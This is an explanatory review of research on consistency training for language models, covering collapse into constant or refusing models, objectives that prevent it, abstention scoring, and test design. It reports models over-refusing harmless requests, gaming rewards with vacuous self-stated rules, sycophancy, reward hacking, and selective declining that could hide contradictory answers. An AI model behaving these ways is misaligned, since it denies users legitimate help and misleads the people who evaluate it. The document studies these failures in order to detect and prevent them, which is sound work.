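They then applied one of seven consistency methods and measured the misbehaviour again. Five of them generate new training examples from the model's own replies, for instance by keeping the reply in which the model is most confident. The other two, BCT and ACT, train the model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would if the cue were absent. BCT does this for the model's words and ACT for its internal activity.

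| Misbehaviour | Runs in which it decreased | Average change with ACT | Average change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

The increase in sycophancy is the result closest to a constant model. The sycophantic models were trained on conversations in which the user's answer was always correct, so confirming it was always the right reply. They learned to say yes to any answer the user proposed, following what Africa and Mani describe as a rigid template of validation and praise. Consistency training usually strengthened this tendency.

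BCT is designed partly to reduce sycophancy, and it can do so on ordinary models. It trains a model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would without the cue. The models here were often already sycophantic without the cue, so the training reproduced their sycophancy.

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training strengthens behaviour that stays the same when the prompt or the sampling changes, and weakens behaviour that doesn't. This would strengthen sycophancy, since agreeing with the user works in any conversation, and weaken reward hacking, since a loophole in one set of tests is useless in another. In support, they found that the training examples produced by a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models, not one model under different conditions. It also covers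 only four kinds of misbehaviour, too few to test a general rule well.

In a control experiment, training models on their own replies without any selection or scoring reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points on average and hardly changed sycophancy (−0.7 points). Self-training alone therefore doesn't explain the increase in sycophancy.

The models didn't drift towards refusing everything, either. On StrongREJECT, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs.

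### How much of this applies to deployed models?

None of these studies reports a collapse in a deployed model. The constant answers come from models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading systems, and from training that used no true answers. He and colleagues point out that developers trained recent leading models on problems whose answers a program can check. A model that always answered "0" would get almost no reward on such problems.

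Deployed models have also had training that may protect them. Africa and Mani found that consistency training increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama base models, which have learned only to continue text. In the versions Meta had further trained to follow instructions, the average change was −0.2 points. However, some developers apply consistency methods before instruction training. Another common safeguard, a small penalty for moving away from the original model, did not protect Shafayat and colleagues' model.

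Larger models may respond better or worse to consistency training. In the 70-billion-parameter models, it removed emergent misalignment entirely but worsened reward hacking, which it usually reduced in the smaller models. Africa and Mani treat these results as exploratory because they had the resources for only one run of each experiment at that size.

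## Which training objectives prevent the collapse, and at what cost?

Consistency training can produce models that meet the specification only by refusing, hedging or always giving the same answer. To prevent this, researchers add terms to the training objective, such as a reward for confident answers or a penalty for needless refusals. Each term rules out some of these models but not others. The main drawbacks of the most effective terms are that models refuse more harmless requests and give less accurate individual answers.

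### Rewarding confidence

An early example is contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and outputs the probability that a statement is true. For each yes/no question, the probe gives a probability p⁺ to the statement that the answer is yes and a probability p⁻ to the statement that it is no. Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

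consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

| p⁺, p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The consistency loss is the same for a hedging probe (first row) and a decisive one (second row), because each probe's two answers add up to 1. Adding the confidence loss makes the hedging probe's combined loss 25 times the decisive probe's. It also rules out constant probes in general, because the best of them, which always answers 0.4, has a combined loss of 0.20, far above the minimum of zero.

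The third row has the same loss as the second, so a probe that swaps true and false does as well as a correct one. A probe could also get a low loss by detecting only whether a statement ends in "yes" or "no", much as Model D relied on the word "not". Burns and colleagues guarded against this by removing the average difference between the "yes" and "no" versions before training.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that the problem extends to any way of sorting questions into two groups, such as by whether they mention a fruit. A probe that outputs (1, 0) for one group and (0, 1) for the other has zero loss, whatever the true answers are. In one experiment, they added one of two unrelated words to each prompt at random, and the probes tended to detect which word was added instead of the truth.

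*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a 2025 successor, searches for mutually predictable labels. This search may share this weakness, since labels that followed an easily spotted word would also be predictable. Other methods from 2025 and 2026 train the language model itself, so they can also change what it says.

### Combining consistency with usefulness

In their position paper, Pres and colleagues advise against training for consistency alone. Developers can train for it alongside the usual rewards for helpfulness and specificity, or afterwards with a penalty for moving far from the original model. The paper gives three mathematical versions of this advice, which differ in how they treat a model that gives no answer.

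The simplest adds the two goals together:

total = usefulness + λ × consistency

Suppose one model's answers average 0.8 for usefulness but contradict each other on 20% of pairs, and the penalty for each contradiction is λ. Its total score is 0.8 − 0.2λ. A silent model that gets 0.1 for usefulness never contradicts itself, so its total is 0.1, which is higher whenever λ is above 3.5. A model that was both useful and consistent would score higher than either, but training may not produce one.

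In the second version, consistency is a strict requirement, and the goal is to find the most useful model that meets it. A silent model is then the best choice only if no consistent model is more useful. Ordinary training usually can't enforce such a requirement, so developers discard inconsistent answers when the model is in use. If they discard every candidate answer, the user gets no answer, just as with a silent model.

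In the third version, training moves the model towards the nearest consistent version of itself. In practice, developers usually sample answers, keep the consistent groups and train the model on those. This can increase refusals. For example, suppose that for both a question and its negation, a model answers yes 40% of the time, answers no 40% of the time and refuses 20% of the time. About a third of its answer pairs are contradictory, and none of those contains a refusal, so discarding them raises the share of refusals to 29%. If training reproduces the remaining data exactly, a second round raises it to 39% and a third to 48%.

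Keeping only pairs with one yes and one no would reverse this effect. Refusals, including any justified ones, would disappear after a single round.

### Taking the vote from another question or an older model

Training with majority voting can collapse because the answers being rewarded also determine the label. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates the two roles. In its first method, a larger model rephrases each question, and the model being trained answers both wordings. The majority answer to each wording is then treated as the correct answer to the other.

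An arbitrary answer to one wording now receives a reward only if it also wins the vote on the other. But the method is effectively a paraphrase check, so a model that answers "0" to every question still gets the full reward. The method can make this constant solution harder to reach but doesn't remove it. Training stayed stable on one set of 7,500 mathematics questions but collapsed on another of about 14,100.

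The second method takes the vote from a teacher, a slowly changing average of the model's earlier versions. Training with this method stayed stable on both sets. The table shows the percent accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model, after training on the larger set. GSM8K contains school-level problems, and the other two tests contain competition problems.

| Source of the labels | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC |
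|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.2 | 26.2 | 21.1 |
| Vote on the same question | 73.4 | 64.1 | 40.8 |
| Vote on the rephrased question | 73.8 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Vote by the teacher | 77.8 | 91.9 | 48.5 |
| True answers | 83.6 | 85.1 | 52.9 |

A constant model would earn full reward here too, once the teacher had come to match it. At the start of training, the teacher keeps about 99% of its old parameters at each update, so it would take about 69 updates to absorb half of any change in the model. By the end, it keeps at least 99.99%, and absorbing half would take at least 6,900 updates. The published training curves cover about 300 updates, so the teacher may have delayed a collapse instead of preventing it.

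A teacher that never changed would exclude the constant solution, because its labels couldn't drift to "0", but its labels couldn't improve either. When Zhang and colleagues froze the teacher for the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy was 88.4% on GSM8K instead of 94.0%, and 78.0% on MATH500 instead of 80.6%.

Both methods also take more computation than training on true answers. The first uses a 32-billion-parameter model to rephrase the questions, and the second needs eight answers to every question from the teacher and eight from the model being trained.

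### A bonus for rare answers

Another approach is to reward variety directly. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) works out how strong this reward, known as exploration, has to be to prevent collapse. Collapse here means that one answer takes over a question, which includes sharpening, where different questions keep different answers.

They found that only collapsed models are stable when exploration is weak, and only models that spread their probability over many answers are stable when it is strong. At intermediate levels, the outcome depends on the model's starting point.

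When exploration pulls all *n* possible answers towards equal probability and each answer's reward is its own probability, the boundaries are 1/*n* and *n*/(4(*n* − 1)), or 0.10 and 0.28 for ten answers. Between them, less exploration is needed to prevent the collapse early on. If the leading answer has a probability of 20% and the other nine are equally likely, a strength of 0.18 is enough to stop it from taking over. If it has already reached 40%, the strength has to be 0.27.

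Above the upper boundary, the model chooses at random among the ten answers, which rules out the constant model but produces another vacuous one.

A bonus for rare answers works differently, and its threshold can be derived by hand. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times, and 15 of the answers agree. Majority voting gives those 15 a reward of 1 and the odd one out a reward of 0. The bonus adds −*c* × ln(share of the group that gave this answer), where *c* sets its strength. The rewards are then

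majority answer: 1 + *c* × ln(16/15)

odd one out: *c* × ln 16

The one answer that differs from the rest gets a higher reward when *c* is above 1/ln 15, or about 0.37. For groups of *G* answers, the threshold is 1/ln(*G* − 1).

The required strength also depends on when the program adds the bonus. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In the example, this increases the reward gap between the majority and the one answer that differs from 1 to about 4.1. A bonus added after the division has to overcome this larger gap. If the answers still vary, a smaller bonus is enough, but it must be about two to three times as strong as one added before the division.

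| Answers per question | Bonus added before the division | Added after, answers still varied | Added after, nearly collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.51 | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 1.53 |
| 64 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 1.95 |

Two experiments support the theory. The first had a small language model answer multiple-choice questions with ten options. Every run collapsed when the bonus was 20% below its predicted threshold, and none did when it was about 20% above. The collapsed models mostly answered every question with the same letter, so they were close to constant models.

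Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 mathematics problems with groups of eight. Without a bonus, 66–79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed after 200 updates. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division reduced this to at most 2%, but adding it after the division made almost no difference.

| Model | One answer is right | At least one of 32 is right | Best of 32, chosen by a separate model, is right |
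|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.4% | – | 60.3% |
| Majority vote | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Majority vote with bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more correct answers among the samples, but it removed nearly all of the improvement in single answers. When a separate model picked the best of 32 answers, the untrained model did better than both trained ones. Hwang and Hwang chose the problems so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them, which made them unusually hard for majority voting.

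They also proved that, for a single question considered alone, exploration that treats all answers alike never changes their order. It can keep a correct minority answer available, but it can't make it the majority answer.

### Making a model's rules match its behaviour

Refusals are a bigger problem when training compares what a model says about itself with what it does. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, in this way. Their program repeats four steps:

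1. It asks the model how it handles a category of requests, such as those that could invoke stereotypes, and the model states a rule.
2. In a separate conversation, it gives the model a request from that category.
3. A jury of language models scores whether the response follows the rule.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the rule to fit the behaviour (explanation training), the behaviour to fit the rule (behaviour training) or both (mixed training).

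A model could get a perfect score by claiming to refuse every request and then refusing every request. During development, models also tended to adopt "be safe" as their only rule, which is too vague to predict anything.

Pres and colleagues used four main safeguards. One is a prompt that asks for concrete criteria, including what the model will and won't write. Another is a jury made up of the same language model given eight different instructions. Four jurors represent moral theories, such as utilitarianism, and four reject them. Jurors are likely to disagree about whether a response follows a vague rule, and disagreement lowers its score.

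The other two apply when training changes behaviour. The program continues ordinary instruction training on 5,000 examples, and another judge gives a reward for engaging with the request:

total reward = jury score + 0.4 × engagement score

The engagement judge accepts a refusal if the stated rule calls for it, so a model that says it refuses everything, and does, would get both rewards in full. Behaviour training guards against this by keeping the rules close to the original ones. In mixed training the rules can change, so the rule prompt and the ordinary instruction training have to guard against it instead.

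The weight of 0.4 also leaves some incentive to refuse. Suppose the jury gives a refusal full marks because it breaks no prohibition, and the engagement judge gives it nothing because it was unnecessary. The refusal's total reward is 1, while a helpful response gets 0.4 plus its jury score. Refusing therefore gets a higher reward whenever the jury would score the helpful response below 0.6.

| Measure | Before training | Explanation training | Mixed training | Behaviour training |
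|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused requests that its rule said it would refuse | 36% | 92% | 91% | 62% |
| Complied with harmful requests (HarmBench) | 15% | – | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Refused harmless requests | 1% | 3% | 7% | 10% |

For the first row, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read each rule and wrote requests close to the rule's boundary. The harmless requests were 300 messages from real chatbot users, and behaviour training raised refusals of these from about 3 to about 30. The paper describes this increase as small, but users would probably notice a model refusing one ordinary request in ten. The printed examples include the behaviour-trained model refusing to settle a family's argument about holiday plans and to write comebacks for a bullied character in a story.

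The results come from one training run per setting. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge stayed within about two percentage points of their original level.

### Rules that never apply

Explanation training can also make rules accurate by making them nearly empty. In one example, a user asks the model to search university applications for signs of "cultural fit" and highlight minority applicants who might struggle with the university's traditional values. The original model's rule forbids discriminatory content, but the model offers to help, so all eight jurors find a contradiction.

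After explanation training, the model still offers to help. Its rule for this category now prohibits giving suicide instructions, recipes for explosives or the home addresses of public figures. All eight jurors accept the response as consistent, even though their instructions require them to reject a rule that isn't relevant to the request. This is close to antecedent failure, because the prohibitions concern requests the user never made.

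It also affects how to interpret the rise from 36% to 92%. If a rule covers only extreme requests, Gemini's test requests will be extreme too, and the model refuses most of those anyway. The rule accurately describes a permissive model, but it may give little information about borderline cases.

A second test does cover borderline cases. Gemini predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 requests, with and without seeing the rule. Based on the published figures, the original rules lowered its accuracy from 73% to about 71%, while the rules after explanation training raised it to about 95%. This suggests the new rules are informative. But if the model complied with about 95% of these requests, a rule amounting to "I refuse only extreme requests" would produce the same gain by leading Gemini to always predict compliance.

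After behaviour training, giving Gemini the rule reduced its accuracy from 78.5% to about 72%. The trained model had become more predictable, but its rules remained vague.

A different scoring method would penalize vague rules directly. In a simpler experiment, Pres and colleagues trained a model to imitate coins with different biases, then asked it for each coin's chance of heads. They scored each answer by the average log probability it assigned to the model's own flips. If the model produces 80 heads in 100 flips, stating 80% scores −0.50 and stating 50% scores −0.69, so hedging lowers the score. On coins that the consistency training hadn't used, the match between stated and actual biases improved from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than stating the average bias for every coin.

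If training could also change the flips, the model could trivially get even this score's maximum of 0 by making every coin always land heads and saying so. Pres and colleagues avoided this by training only the stated biases and penalizing changes to the flips.

They wanted a similar score for the safety rules, with each juror estimating how likely a response was under the rule. The estimates varied too little to guide training, so they asked jurors only whether the response satisfied the rule. They call this the biggest limitation of the method. With the simpler question, a rule that permits almost anything gets the same score as one that predicts the response exactly.

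The problem was clearest with Qwen3-8B, which complied with nearly every request in the training data. Its jurors agreed almost unanimously from the start, and its consistency score levelled off at around 0.8, similar to Llama's. But the training data almost never tested its rules about refusing. A vague rule could score as well as a specific one, since both allowed the model to comply. In later tests, the rules predicted compliance almost perfectly and refusals poorly.

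Pres and colleagues recommend, but have not yet tested, training on requests from both sides of the boundary, including some that the model refuses. This amounts to requiring witnesses for each part of the rule.

### Extra refusals from simpler training

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) found a similar increase in refusals when they used BCT and ACT to make models ignore misleading cues, in this case jailbreaks (wordings designed to get a model to answer a harmful request). The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

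| Training | Complied with disguised harmful requests | Answered harmless requests (XSTest) | Answered harmless requests (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

The harmless requests were ones that look harmful, so these figures overstate how often ordinary users would be refused. With only 86 requests from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak, BCT's decline on XSTest might be due to chance, but its decline on WildJailbreak is too large for that. In Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model, BCT left the XSTest result unchanged at 93.0% and lowered the WildJailbreak result from 97.1% to 89.4%.

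The training data may explain much of the increase. Irpan and colleagues used only harmful requests that the model refused when they were stated plainly but answered when they were disguised, so every example taught it to refuse. Developers normally also include harmless requests that look harmful, paired with helpful answers. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding these would solve the problem, but they left them out to compare the methods on their own.

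BCT training against sycophancy used multiple-choice questions as the plain prompts, so the model learned to repeat answers instead of refusals. It resisted a user's wrong suggestion 89.2% of the time, up from 86.0%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 90.3% to 89.1%.

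## When should a model be allowed not to answer?

The main objection to a coverage condition is that a model under pressure to answer will guess when it doesn't have the answer, and may also comply with requests it should refuse.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 article in *Nature*, gives figures on the harm guessing can do. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first with no instruction about guessing and then with an instruction to always give its best guess.

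| Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer | Errors among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |
| Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 78% |

For every 100 questions, the instruction added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones. The model apparently didn't know the answers to most of the questions it had previously left unanswered, though a tester who only counted answers might have thought it was evading them.

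Ordinary grading already encourages guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use right-or-wrong grading. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Requiring models to answer a large share of questions would encourage guessing further, so testers need a way to rule out vacuous refusals without penalizing justified ones.

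### How errors rise with coverage

In selective prediction, a model answers only when it is confident enough. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a common version in which the model declines if the probability it gives to its best answer is below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions the model answers, but usually makes the remaining answers more accurate. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate on the answered questions against coverage.

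Suppose a model takes a test of 100 four-option questions. It is 95% confident on 40 questions, 80% confident on 30, 60% on 20 and 30% on 10, and these figures match how often it is right.

| Answers when confidence is at least | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Errors among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| 80% | 70% | 62 | 8 | 11% |
| 60% | 90% | 74 | 16 | 18% |
| 30% | 100% | 77 | 23 | 23% |

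Raising the coverage floor from 70% to 90% would force this model to answer the 20 questions on which it is only 60% confident, which would double its wrong answers from 8 to 16.

A model that picks options at random has a flat curve. About 75% of its answers are wrong at any coverage, because declining more often doesn't make the remaining answers more accurate. A model that always refuses has no curve, since it gives no answers. The curve therefore helps to distinguish a model that declines when unsure from one that declines arbitrarily, although the tester needs to know the correct answers to draw it.

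If a model gives no probabilities, its consistency can indicate its confidence. In another experiment in the *Nature* article, models answered each question twice and declined if the answers disagreed. This cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of the SimpleQA questions to 14%, while its right answers fell only from 49% to 42%.

### Making a wrong answer cost more than no answer

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the tester will score each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where *t* is a confidence level that the tester chooses. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its average score for answering is

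p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model is 80% confident, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. At 60% confidence, it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so declining is better.

The next table applies the rule to the same 100 questions.

| Policy | t = 0 (no penalty) | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
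|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at 95% confidence | 38 | 36 | **32** | **20** |
| Answers at 80% or more | 62 | 54 | **38** | −10 |
| Answers at 60% or more | 74 | **58** | 26 | −70 |
| Answers everything | **77** | 54 | 8 | −130 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 25 | −50 | −200 | −650 |

In each column, the policy of answering exactly when confidence is above *t* gets the best score (77, 58, 38 and 20). A model that knows *t* can therefore get the best score at every level by adjusting when it answers, but no single policy is best if the tester keeps *t* secret. A constant model that always picks the first option would score the same as the guesser if the right answers were spread evenly over the options.

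The refusing model always scores zero, which can be higher than the scores of models that answer. In the *Nature* experiment, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero on SimpleQA with penalties of 3 and 9, even though the prompts stated the scoring rule. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, it is fair to rank the refusing model above them, because users would be better off without their answers. But a tester looking for empty models should require a score clearly above zero instead of only ranking models against each other.

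The *Nature* article also gives an equivalent version, which ranks models in the same order. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns *t* and a wrong answer earns nothing. At *t* = 0.75, however, a model that always refuses gets 75%, which looks respectable next to the 84.5% of the best policy in the table. Both versions need known answers, so a tester can apply them to only part of a consistency test.

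### A formal limit on avoiding errors and covering everything

Even an ideal learner can't always avoid errors without leaving something out. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove this in a formal setting where a "language" is an infinite set of strings, representing everything that is correct. The learner has a list of candidate languages and sees random strings from one of them, the target. It then has to generate new strings from the target.

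Validity, also called consistency, means that the learner eventually stops producing strings outside the target language. Breadth means that it can eventually produce every string in the target language that it hasn't seen. A model that only outputs "I am a language model" makes no errors but has almost no breadth.

The theorem concerns lists that are not identifiable in the limit, meaning that no learner can always eventually work out which language is the target. Most interesting lists are of this kind. No learner can achieve both validity and breadth on such a list if a program can decide whether any given string is among the learner's possible outputs. Models that write one token at a time meet that condition. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already shown that validity alone is always achievable if the list is countable.

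A small example shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose the strings are whole numbers, and either all of them are valid or all but one are. At any point the learner has seen only finitely many numbers, so it can't tell whether a missing number is forbidden or just hasn't come up yet. A learner that leaves nothing out will produce the forbidden number if there is one. It could instead always leave out the smallest number it hasn't seen. A forbidden number eventually becomes the smallest unseen one, so the learner's output is valid from then on. But if every number is valid, this learner always leaves out a valid one.

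The loss in this example is tiny, and later work shows that learners can often get close to full breadth. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) shows that validity is always compatible with essentially perfect breadth if we measure breadth by the share of the target covered along a fixed ordering of the strings. In the worst case, though, a valid learner still has to leave local gaps. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) achieves breadth by allowing rare errors, but *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) finds lists for which allowing more errors doesn't increase breadth.

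Kalavasis and colleagues also show that the conflict disappears for any countable list if the learner sees examples of invalid strings as well as valid ones. They compare this to the human feedback that developers use after a model's initial training.

The theorem is about infinite languages, so it doesn't imply that a model must stay silent on any particular test. But it is a reason not to require a model to answer everything a user could ask and make no errors. A coverage condition is easier to defend on a limited set of questions that the model should be able to answer.

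### Which questions should the model have to answer?

A reasonable set contains questions that the model answers correctly when asked in other ways and that no policy forbids it to answer.

The wording of a question can make a model decline even when it could have answered. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models logic questions whose answers were all true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had a similar effect. When Ling and colleagues repeated the declined questions without the extra option, the models got about 66% right.

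Guessing alone would get 50% right. If the models could reliably answer some questions and guessed on the rest, they could reliably answer only about a third (0.32 + 0.68/2 = 0.66). Declining to answer the others may have been justified. A tester can look for that third by asking each question in several ways and keeping those that the model gets right every time. A model that guesses independently on each of five true-or-false versions has only a 3% chance of getting them all right.

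The models' explanations don't help with this choice. When Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had been unable to answer or the question had been unanswerable, the models answered that the question was unanswerable at least 94.6% of the time.

Choosing required questions this way gives a weak model a short list, and a model can shorten its list by withholding answers it could give. Testers should therefore report the length of each list and compare models on the questions their lists share. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes questions that nobody can answer from those that a particular model can't. Testers can remove the questions that nobody can answer from every model's list.

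An evaluation can also include a separate set of requests that the model should decline. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research, and includes 15 more that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on those 15, so judging a model requires its results on both sets.

*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) pairs answerable and unanswerable questions more closely. It makes an unanswerable puzzle by deleting one example from a solvable one, so the model should solve the original and decline the altered version. This consistency check requires different behaviour on the two questions, so a model that always declines or always answers fails every pair.

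### How often do models refuse or answer wrongly?

Needless refusals have become rare on the best-known tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models prompts from ten public test sets and found the classic over-refusal sets "close to saturated". *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports low rates even for some older, small models. Llama-3-8B refused 4.22% of the safe prompts in XSTest, and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.44%. But results vary by test, and several models refused much more on XSTest than on another set, OR-Bench. Training can also bring needless refusals back, as Self-CTRL's behaviour training did.

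On the available figures, failing to decline is a bigger problem. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on a mix of answerable questions and questions with false premises, missing information or no known answer. Larger models did little better, and training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal activity reflects whether a problem is solvable, even when they fail to decline an unsolvable one.

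*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test that used invented microbe names. The prompt explicitly allowed the reply "NA", but 33.6% of the replies from 57 models placed the invented species in a group. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B.

A coverage floor that applied to all these questions would reduce needless refusals but also encourage models to invent answers. Measuring needless refusals and invented answers separately avoids this if the test contains enough answerable and unanswerable questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses a version of AbstentionBench in which 44.7% of the 8,220 prompts are unanswerable. A model that always refuses would therefore respond correctly to 44.7% of the prompts, and a model that never refuses could get at most 55.3% right.

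### Silence that hides a contradiction

A model can also decline selectively. If Model A from the earlier example had also declined the 4 pairs on which it contradicted itself, its conditional violation rate would have fallen from 5% to zero. Its coverage would have fallen only from 80% to 76%, still above a floor of 70%. Only the worst-case rate would have stayed the same, because it counts skipped pairs as violations.

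An honest model might decline the same 4 pairs, for example because it answers each question twice and stays silent when its answers disagree. A dishonest model might decline them to hide that it tells different users different things. The replies would look the same, so the tester can't infer the motive from them. The tester can instead fix the questions in advance and count every refusal, so that neither model gains by declining.

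Rabanser and colleagues describe a similar problem in lending. A bank that wants to avoid a certain group could make its model report low confidence for those applicants, then send them through a long review instead of rejecting them. The model could remain accurate, and regulators would see few rejections. They propose comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy on an auditor's reference set. If the model is right much more often than its confidence implies, the uncertainty may be artificial. This only works if the reference set includes enough of the affected applicants.

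A consistency test needs the same breadth of questions. If 20 of 1,000 pairs concern one subject and the model declines all 20 but answers the rest, its overall coverage is still 98%. The tester should set a minimum coverage for each important subject as well as for the whole test. If a developer later shows that its policy required a refusal, the tester can remove that question from future tests for every model, but shouldn't exclude questions just because a model refused them.

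A cluster of refusals on answerable questions doesn't prove that a model is dishonest. Ling and colleagues produced many such refusals just by adding an option to the prompt, so a tester who finds a cluster should first ask the same questions in another format.
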